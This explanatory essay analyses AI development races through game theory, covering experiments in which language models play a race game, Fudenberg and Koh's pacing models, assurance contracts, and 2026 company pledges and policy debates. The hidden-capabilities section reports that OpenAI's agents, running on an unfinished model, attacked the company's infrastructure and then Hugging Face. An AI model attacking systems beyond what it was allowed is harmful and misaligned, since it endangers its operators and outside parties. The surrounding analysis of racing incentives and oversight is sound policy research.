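Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player version of the race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. People chose it 56 per cent of the time, and the three Gemini models 73 to 83 per cent.

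Models with similar averages can behave differently. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90, which roughly fits the payoffs. GPT-5-nano was mostly safe at every level of risk, even 10 per cent, where two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. People differed from each other far more than the runs of most individual models did.

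Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played with more competitors, in 180 races altogether.

| Share of unsafe choices | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Han's theory predicts that unsafe behaviour wins across a wider range of risks as the number of competitors grows. Neither model became steadily less safe as groups grew. But this is a poor test of the theory, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

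When GPT-5-nano had no instructions about its attitude to risk, it chose unsafe development 20 per cent of the time while leading or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent of the time while last, apparently to avoid falling behind. When the instructions described a company head with a taste for risk, it chose unsafe development more often while leading or tied than while last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because players that are often unsafe move faster and so are more likely to be in the lead.

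Such instructions had a much larger effect than a player's position. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used language models to plan its releases could therefore get very different advice by changing a sentence in the prompt.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison, which may have done better. Without those results, a safe choice could be a response to the word "safe" as easily as a judgement about the risk.

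### A race without a shared threshold

In both experiments, only a player who finishes first or ties for first can suffer a setback. A player who comes second keeps all earnings from the rounds, however many of them were unsafe. A player's unsafe choice hurts the rival only by taking business or the prize, not by exposing the rival to danger, so unsafe choices never add up to a collective harm. In the collective-risk experiments by Milinski and others, by contrast, everyone in a group that missed its target could lose, but no player gained a lead by contributing less.

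The race experiments therefore show how people and language models behave when speed is rewarded and the risk falls only on the player who takes it, but not whether a player would refrain from being the third to skip if that harmed everyone. A direct test in the running example would have five players compete for a market and all lose 4 if three or more skipped. With a market of 6, players who were free to talk might still agree on which two could skip. With a market of 12, any such agreement should fail, because each of the other three would gain by skipping too.

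## When the danger depends on the leader's capability

In the running example, harm depends on how many developers skip, so two of the five can always skip safely. Some dangers from AI may depend instead on how capable the most advanced system is. If a system becomes dangerous once it is too capable for existing safety methods, a single developer endangers everybody by building one. The other four add nothing to the danger as long as their systems remain less capable.

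The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the threshold is a level of capability that one racing firm can cross alone. A disaster ends both firms' profits, whichever of them caused it, whereas each unsafe team in Han's races mainly risked its own winnings.

### A moving safety line

Two firms each choose, at every moment, a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A year of racing adds one unit to a firm's capability. The safety line is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises by g units a year, where g is between 0 and 1, and neither firm can change that rate. A firm on the line stays on it by developing at speed g.

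Danger depends on D, the distance between the more capable firm and the safety line. The hazard λ is the rate at which disaster arrives. At a hazard of 0.03, firms that have survived so far face roughly a 3 per cent chance of disaster in the next year. In the model,

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0.

Here λ₀ is a possible jump in danger at the line, and φ is any further danger that builds as the leader moves beyond it. Pausing above the line doesn't end the danger at once, because the leader's existing system remains dangerous until safety catches up.

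If the firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, the first firm earns profits at the rate

exp(α × A₁ − β × A₂).

With α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 10 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 6 per cent. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a firm always develops at full speed, with a pacing strategy, in which its speed depends on where the two firms stand. Under pacing, tied firms race while they are below the safety line and develop at speed g once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they keep racing. A firm that is behind races to catch up, which adds no danger, and the leader decides whether and when to wait.

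### Three ranges of danger

The simplest case is a hazard that is the same everywhere above the line. Suppose safety advances half as fast as a racing firm (g = 0.5), α and β are 0.10 and 0.06, and firms discount future profits at r = 0.06 a year. If two firms on the line pace forever, their profits grow by 2 per cent a year without any danger. If both race, profits grow by 4 per cent a year until disaster ends them. For each unit of a firm's current yearly profit, the two paths are worth

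pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 0.04 = 25

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)) = 1 / (0.02 + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

which is 0.02 in the example. Below that, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium. Either firm could start racing and do at least as well as if both had raced, whatever its rival did.

The second cutoff concerns a leader whose rival always races. A leader on the safety line that slows from full speed to g gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth, or 5 percentage points a year, and avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. The leader loses the same amount to the rival's progress either way, so β does not affect this cutoff. Racing in every situation is therefore an equilibrium only if λ is at most 5 per cent.

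| Hazard above the line | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Chance of disaster within 20 years if both race | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 33 | 18% | Racing |
| 3% | 25 | 20 | 45% | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 25 | 12.5 | 70% | Pacing |

At 1 per cent, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they have no collective action problem, even though disaster is certain if they race for long enough. Any objection has to come from the people outside the firms who would also suffer.

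Between 2 and 5 per cent, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Both prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race forever will race too. Slowing down alone would not make the firm safer once the rival had caught up, because the danger would then depend on the rival's capability.

Above 5 per cent, a leader on the safety line would rather slow down for a while than race on, even if its rival never slowed. This helps a firm that is tied with its rival on the line, because pausing puts the rival in the lead and so gives the rival its own reason to slow down.

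### When waiting costs too much

Even firms that follow the pacing strategy will not always pause. At a hazard of 3 per cent, two tied firms above the line will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes no more than about five years. If the wait is longer, the lost growth and the danger during the pause outweigh the benefit of reaching safety, so they race on. After about five years of racing, two firms that started on the line would be too far above it to pause. At a hazard of 6 per cent, tied firms would accept a wait of up to about 11.5 years.

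A large lead also discourages the leader from waiting. At a hazard of 3 per cent, a leader on the safety line will wait for a follower only if the follower can catch up within about nine years. A follower that wants the leader to slow down has a reason to race, because the leader loses less by waiting when the gap is smaller.

The leader will pace only if it also expects the follower to start pacing once it has caught up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a small lead could pace until its rival drew level. If the rival then kept racing, the leader would expect 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make the leader race.

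### When danger grows with distance

The hazard may also rise as the leader moves further above the line. Fudenberg and Koh then use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing together from the line worth exactly as much. If R is that value per unit of current profit,

λ_eff = 1/R − (r − α + β).

The cutoffs for the two strategies stay the same, except that λ_eff replaces λ. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.2 percentage points for every year the firms race. With the other numbers unchanged, R is about 20.3 and the effective hazard is about 2.9 per cent, so both racing and pacing are equilibria.

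Pacing would no longer be an equilibrium if firms discounted the future at 12 per cent a year instead of 6. Most of the danger lies far in the future, so the higher rate would lower the effective hazard to about 1.8 per cent. A company that needs to impress investors this year could discount the future just as heavily.

Faster safety progress favours pacing. It makes racing less dangerous, but it also lets firms that pace develop faster, which reduces what they could gain by racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as large as the first. In the constant-hazard example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers one cutoff from 2 to 1.6 per cent and the other from 5 to 4 per cent.

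This suggests a link to shared testing, although g is fixed in the model. If shared tests help safety research advance, each skipped test could lower g and make it harder for the leading firms to hold back. The number of skipped tests would then matter even though a single firm can cross the line.

### Bounds on the chance of disaster

In the strategies so far, firms react only to current capabilities and the safety line. They could also react to each other's past behaviour, for example by pacing until one of them departs from the agreed speed and then racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain permanent pacing if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and pacing is worth at least as much to both firms as racing. The threat is credible because a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too.

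But cooperation between firms may be less safe than pacing. In the example, at a constant hazard of 3 per cent, the firms can take turns at risky development in equilibrium, and each earns more than it would by pacing. This is possible when r + λ is less than α and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs. The public would face a danger that pacing avoids, and the firms would not want to change their agreement.

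Fudenberg and Koh also give a result that holds in every equilibrium, including those that depend on past behaviour. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level on the safety line race forever. The discounting condition is demanding, since in the example it requires a discount rate of at least 32 per cent a year.

They also derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date when g exceeds 0.5 and r exceeds α. A firm that races can always secure at least the payoff it would get if both firms raced. It can sometimes secure more by pausing, because its rival then leads and has its own profits to protect. Applying this argument repeatedly, from later dates back to earlier ones, raises the payoff each firm can guarantee itself. An equilibrium cannot be so dangerous that the firms' profits fall below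 these guarantees.

The limit can rule out some of the danger only when the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff. Up to that cutoff, racing forever is itself an equilibrium, so a limit that covers every equilibrium cannot be lower than the risk from racing. At a constant hazard of 3 per cent a year, for instance, no such limit could be below 45 per cent over 20 years.

### Hidden capabilities

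AI companies often have internal models more capable than their released ones. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Rivals that judged OpenAI by its released models would have underestimated its capabilities.

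To study this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of L years between a firm developing a capability and releasing it. Until release, rivals can't see the capability, and it produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly starts racing while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. The rival may then race too, but it can never catch up if the first firm keeps racing.

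At a constant hazard of 3 per cent in the example, secret racing is worth

50 − 30 × e^(−0.02L)

per unit of profit at the time the firm's hidden progress first reaches the market. With no lag this is 20, the value of racing together. With a lag of about nine years it reaches 25, the value of pacing. The table gives the longest lag at which pacing can still be an equilibrium.

| Hazard above the line | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
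|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 2.1% | 10 months |
| 2.5% | 4.3 years |
| 3% | 9.1 years |
| 4% | 23 years |
| 5% or more | Any lag |

A lag of a few months would therefore matter only if the hazard were close to the lower cutoff. But profits in AI may respond to new capabilities much faster than in this example. If all the yearly rates were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long. At a hazard of 25 per cent a year, a lag of just over five months would then be enough to make secret racing worthwhile.

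Racing together also remains an equilibrium for every lag and every level of hazard. This is consistent with the earlier result that a high hazard rules out the racing strategy, because the version with a lag uses a weaker definition of equilibrium. Under that definition, a firm can plan to race even in situations where racing would no longer be in its interest.

The assumption that unreleased models are harmless is doubtful. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes how OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company's infrastructure and then Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The agents ran on a model that OpenAI had apparently not finished training. If danger begins before release, a secret race endangers everyone before rivals know about it. Such a race should also be somewhat less profitable, since the firm faces the danger before it earns anything from its progress.

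Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. For example, they could open their research to an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Rivals would then learn of a firm's progress sooner, so firms would gain less from racing in secret.

### Openness and trust

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh use a different model to study how news and trust affect restraint. Danger again depends on the leader's capability. But each of the two firms develops at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

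If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than a firm would if it thought its rival would make no more progress. The first to stop knows that the other will see this and stop too. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing forever can also be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first falls further behind and the danger keeps growing until its rival finds out.

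Trust here means a firm's confidence that its rival is rational and not committed to racing whatever happens. The result applies to firms that already prefer to stop if their rival stops too. With little trust, every equilibrium has the firms racing until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

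When trust is moderate, a modest increase in openness can make matters worse. If a firm can learn sooner that its rival has stopped, it is more willing to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. A larger increase can restore the equilibrium in which both stop at once.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify the case for openness in another way. They model states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology and find that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race less risky than private knowledge, except when a small lead is close to decisive. In that case, states that discover they are evenly matched may cut corners on safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a small gap makes the leader more willing to wait. The results differ partly because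 profits in the latter model change smoothly with a firm's lead, so being slightly ahead never wins everything.

### How far the assumptions hold

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has only two firms. Axios reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause". If the model included a third developer that always raced, that developer would eventually cross the safety line by itself. Restraint by the other two would reduce their profits without preventing the danger, though it could still delay it. In the example, a developer one unit below the line would need two years to reach it.

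*Racing to Ruin* extends its result for firms that immediately see each other stop to any number of firms. Once all but one have stopped, the last prefers to stop too, and the others can foresee this. The argument fails if even one developer who could reach the frontier would refuse to stop.

Real firms are far from knowing exactly where the safety line is, though the model also assumes they do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which tries to derive common limits for dangerous capabilities, proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk but reports important uncertainty about the numbers. It finds even less data on biological risk.

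Pacing can be dangerous if the firms misjudge where the line is. Suppose both place it one unit too high and develop at speed g, just below where they believe it is. If the hazard is 3 per cent everywhere above the true line, the chance of disaster within 20 years is about 45 per cent, the same as from racing. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.4 percentage points per unit of distance, the chance is about 8 per cent, compared with 33 per cent from racing. Pacing based on a rough estimate is therefore much safer if danger grows gradually than if it jumps at the line.

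Development costs nothing in the model, which makes racing look too attractive. If racing used up half of a firm's profits and slower development cost proportionately less, firms would do equally well by pacing together or racing together at a hazard of about 0.7 per cent, instead of 2 per cent.

Finally, the firms count only their own lost profits as the harm from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses. At a hazard of 1 per cent, racing is worth 8.3 more than pacing to each firm. Pacing would be worth more if each firm also counted a public loss of more than about 117 times one firm's current yearly profit, or roughly $1.2 trillion for firms that each earn $10 billion a year. This calculation leaves out the public's gains from faster progress, but a disaster that destroyed the whole industry could easily cost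 more than that.

### Warnings that rivals may not believe

Developers may learn about the danger at different times, and a developer that warns its rivals also stands to gain if they slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem for two AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

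The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. Labs in the trap fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for taking action. Even a convincing warning then doesn't lead to joint action.

Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs illustrate how such a trap could work. At a hazard of 3 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so firms may keep doing whichever they already do. If a warning raised racing firms' estimate of the hazard from 1 to 3 per cent, pacing would become possible, but neither firm would have a reason to slow down first. A firm with a lead would have a reason to do so if the estimate rose above 5 per cent.

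*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account of a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger. In the paper's winner-takes-all race, greater fear of disaster hardly reduces the pressure to deploy first. A warning shot might even speed up the race if each side rated its own prospects above its rival's. It would help if it led to new rules, such as liability for harm, that changed what the racers stood to gain or lose.

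The early-warning model's second result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing only what makes the danger look worse. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the lab has found a serious danger. If the lab always warns when it has found one, and warns 30 per cent of the time when it hasn't, a warning raises the rival's estimate only to 27 per cent. If the rival could detect four out of five false warnings, a warning that passed the rival's checks would raise the estimate to 65 per cent.

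This fits the paper's conclusion that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. Labs with similar capabilities may be best able to verify each other's evidence. But if a small lead is worth a great deal, they also have the most to lose by slowing down for a false warning.

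## Commitments that depend on what others do

A developer willing to hold back only if its rivals do can write that condition into its promise. In an assurance contract, each party promises to contribute only if enough others make the same promise. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, collecting money only if a project reaches its target. Like the refund in Palfrey and Rosenthal's model, this arrangement means nobody tests in vain, but it also binds those who have signed once enough others have.

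Treaties often have a similar minimum-participation clause. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005, after Russia's ratification met the emissions requirement. Counting emissions as well as countries prevented many small emitters from bringing the treaty into force by themselves. An agreement among AI developers of unequal size could count shares of computing power for the same reason.

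### How many must join

Suppose the five developers consider a contract that takes effect once m of them sign. Those that signed must then run the tests, and the others skip them. If fewer than m sign, the contract has no effect, all five skip the tests, and each ends with −3.

With m = 3, a developer that sees exactly two others sign gains by signing, because it gets 0 instead of −3. Once three have signed, each of the other two gets 1 by staying out instead of 0 by signing. The contract therefore lets the developers escape universal skipping, but the ten equilibria in which two developers skip remain. If the developers decide one after another, the first two refuse, knowing that the last three will then have to sign.

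With m = 5, one refusal stops the contract from taking effect, so no developer can free-ride on the others' signatures. This also removes the equilibria with two skips, but only if a refusal would lead everyone to skip. A developer that expected three others to keep testing without a contract would refuse to sign, skip testing and get a payoff of 1. If T is certain to be 3, the contract also requires two tests that prevent no harm.

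Those two tests are worth more when nobody knows T. If T is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5, skipping is dominant, as shown earlier, and no developer complies without a contract. If there is a binding contract, exactly m developers sign it, because a signatory that withdrew would end the contract, while an outsider that joined would give up 1 to cut its expected loss by only 0.8.

| Minimum number of signatories | Developers outside | Chance of harm if T is 3 | Chance of harm if T could be 1 to 5 |
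|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If all five developers decide simultaneously, nobody signing is still an equilibrium, because one signature changes nothing. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays those who signed if too few others did. Even a payment of 0.1 would give a developer a reason to sign when no one else does. If enough developers sign for this reason, the contract takes effect and the organiser pays nothing.

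A contract with three signatories and a known T of 3 needs no enforcement, because each signatory is pivotal and would lose 3 by breaking its promise. With a fourth signatory, one of them could break its promise without causing harm. When T could be anything from 1 to 5, every signatory gains by breaking its promise. In Barrett and Dannenberg's poker-chip game, most students broke their pledges when they didn't know the threshold. Maintaining a safety margin therefore requires penalties or scruples.

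A minimum participation requirement cannot bind those who stay outside the agreement. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, yet it would have shared in any benefit to the climate. In a related objection to an AI treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that there were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified that treaty, and that four more countries have acquired the bomb since. Three of those four, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined. This doesn't show how many others would have built weapons without the treaty, but it does show that a treaty most countries accept can still leave out some of those that matter most.

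### Offers to pause if everyone else does

The campaign StopTheRace.ai called for a protest on 21 March 2026 outside the offices of major AI companies. It wanted the companies to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop too, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026). This would be an assurance contract that takes effect only if every company joins.

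Shapira's *Special Report* replays an interview in which Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. He replied, "I think so," but added that the coordination would be hard. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic had also shown interest in such a pause, but that its new Responsible Scaling Policy made no explicit commitment.

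A promise that takes effect only if every developer joins is safe to give but unlikely to take effect. If five developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of joining, all five join in 59 per cent of cases and at least four join in 92 per cent. If the condition covered every AI company in the world, unanimity would be far less likely, and a company with no prospect of building a dangerous system could block the agreement. Naming only the developers that could reach the frontier would be more practical.

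The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that such statements mean much. After headlines reported that Anthropic had called for a pause, he objected in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* that the company wanted people to discuss an option it was unlikely ever to take, and could always point to less cautious rivals. He called this "cost-free" rhetoric. An assurance contract also requires nothing of its signatories until enough parties join, which makes it attractive to sign. But they can't back out once that happens. Rivals learn little from an executive who expresses sympathy for a pause, because doing so involves no such commitment.

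A company could make its offer more informative by publishing the text, naming the rivals that must accept, and saying how each would check that the others comply.

### When one rival's skip releases the rest

A release clause works in the opposite direction. It lets a party that is already complying stop because somebody else has.

Suppose all five developers promise to run the tests until a rival skips them, and everyone expects the others to stop testing as soon as one does. A developer that skips first then ends with −3 instead of 1. Full compliance becomes an equilibrium, which it is not in the original game. But a single skip is now enough to cause the harm, whereas the group could previously withstand two. In effect, the clause lowers T from 3 to 1 and turns the game into a stag hunt.

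Release clauses are risky because a first skip may happen for reasons that no threat can deter, such as a mistake, a government request or a shortage of staff. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of such a skip, independently of the others. Without release clauses, three or more skip, and the harm occurs, in about 0.1 per cent of cases. If a single skip releases everyone and all of them use the release, the harm occurs in 23 per cent of cases. If it takes two skips to release the rest, it occurs in 2.3 per cent. Releasing the others only after a second skip therefore keeps some deterrence and removes most of the added risk.

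A developer released from its commitment may skip but does not have to. After one skip, a second developer can gain by following, but a third would lose 3, so well-informed developers might stop at two. They are less likely to stop there if they all get the same news on the same day and each assumes that the others will act on it. Every developer then has a personal threshold of 1, which is the easiest setting for a cascade.

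The leading companies' safety frameworks include different kinds of exceptions to their commitments. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

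The last condition prevents a downward spiral. If two companies each had to hold their standards above the other's, neither could keep undercutting the other, and standards would settle just above those of the least careful developer. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because a company can argue, as discussed earlier, that one more skip makes little difference. Four companies could each reason this way and conclude that their own change was harmless.

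Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, sets a looser condition. It recommends some measures for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do much less good if only some developers apply them, and warns that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This resembles a minimum-participation clause without a number, so rivals cannot tell how many of them must act before Google DeepMind considers itself committed, or how many would have to stop before it considers itself free of the commitment.

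In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The previous version had said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

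If all five developers adopted a rule that binds only a developer with a significant lead over all the others, it would bind at most one of them, and in a close race it would bind none. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, by contrast, a leader that trusts its rival to pace later is more willing to wait when its lead is small. Anthropic's condition is easier to understand if Anthropic does not trust its rivals in this way.

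### The pledges of 2026

Most of the commitments that AI companies made later in 2026 do not depend on what others do. They also require less than a pause would.

In a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by Free Beacon. The letter does not bind its signatories or their employers.

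*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) summarises three steps that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI then made the same pledge.

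Anthropic began to carry out that pledge in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from the nonprofit METR, which will publish its risk assessments. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

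Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the pledge excellent but says the companies are holding back part of the access they promised.

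An outside evaluator can at least disagree in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. A rival that wants to know whether Anthropic is keeping its promises can learn more from such a review than from the company's own announcements.

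The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and is only "morally binding".

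The signatories also agreed to meet and develop common standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep their commitments while running tests that can't be compared. The Accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Its text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to these controls whether or not the law requires them, and allows that it "may make sense" to turn them into law later.

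Unlike the release clauses, an unconditional promise of this kind gives the other signatories no written excuse to follow if one breaks it, but it also has no penalty to deter the first breach. Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that even one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026, in Greek). In the running example, his view means that T is 1.

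That is part of his case for legislation. On 30 November he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments that also cover internal training and use, compulsory tests by public agencies or licensed third parties, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a more capable model may help improve future ones, and limits that tie the pace of development to progress in safety. Authorities could block the training or use of a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities.

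Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction alone. It has begun to assess the risks of internal training and use, and it moved the first stage of training its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei denied that a security incident had caused the delay. The company also plans to try a 14-day waiting period, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Accepting 14 days alone, and 60 to 90 if rivals must accept them too, is much like joining an assurance contract, although Anthropic has not described its position that way.

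Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted far more, including Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Others had distrusted the source of the proposals since September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown that held every developer in its current position would preserve Anthropic's lead, which gives rivals a reason to refuse even if they share its fears.

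### Whether to stop alone

By late 2026, some people who feared a catastrophe from AI were arguing that a careful company should stop developing it even if its rivals continued. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, named this position SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argued against it in *Against SURA*. By his definition, SURA also holds that employees of careful companies should quit and that careful countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, regardless of whether others continue.

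Alexander does not oppose a joint pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks opponents who treat every proposal for a mutual, verified pause as a plan to pause alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, summarises Alexander's case against SURA as a choice between two plans. Plan A is a global pause, and Plan C is everything else, which the world falls back on if Plan A fails. Alexander thinks Plan A would be better but probably won't happen, so people should work for it without hurting their chances under Plan C.

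Those chances depend on who leads the race. Under Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin summarizes it, careful companies build the largest lead they can. When AI is about to become dangerous, they pause together, concentrate on making one system safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies had already stopped and their worried staff had quit, the least careful companies would be the first to approach dangerous AI, with nobody inside to object. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

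The dispute turns partly on quantities that nobody has measured. Let a be the chance of a joint pause if a careful company carries on, and let stopping alone raise that chance by Δ. Let z be the risk of catastrophe under a joint pause. Without one, the risk is x if the careful company stays in the race and y if it leaves. Leaving lowers the total risk if

Δ > (1 − a)(y − x) / (y − z).

Suppose a is 10 per cent, z is 5 per cent and x is 25 per cent. If the company's departure raises the risk without a joint pause from 25 to 30 per cent, it must also raise the chance of a joint pause by more than 18 percentage points to reduce the overall risk. If the risk would rise only to 26 per cent, about 4 points are enough. Every company has reason to consider itself safer than its rivals, and one that considers itself much safer will therefore see little point in leaving.

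Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A is best but probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He accepts that the world should prepare for both plans, but doubts that this means each person or group should. He thinks employees who resign and raise the alarm obviously attract attention, and that racing uses up time that safety work needs. He expects moderate forms of SURA to help Plan A and, with less confidence, Plan C. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would build the technology anyway, which is the argument from inefficacy applied to a whole company.

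Plan C also has to work. Mowshowitz thinks the companies would very likely fail to carry it out well, even if a solution exists. In the exchange he reproduces, Oliver Habryka finds it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. If Plan C is nearly hopeless, x and y are both close to 100 per cent, and the careful company's presence hardly matters. Even a small rise in the chance of a joint pause would then justify leaving.

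Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He defends a rule he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He argues that Plan C fails this test because each side can tell itself that it is the good one and must therefore accelerate, which makes the plan as useful to reckless developers as to careful ones. Buterin sees little practical difference between the plan and openly nationalist calls to win the race.

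If all five developers in the running example followed Plan C, each would race to keep the lead away from the other four. Buterin's rule explains why that is a bad policy for the group. It is less clear what a company should do under the rule when its rivals ignore it, which is the situation Alexander has in mind. Buterin claims only medium confidence in his argument.

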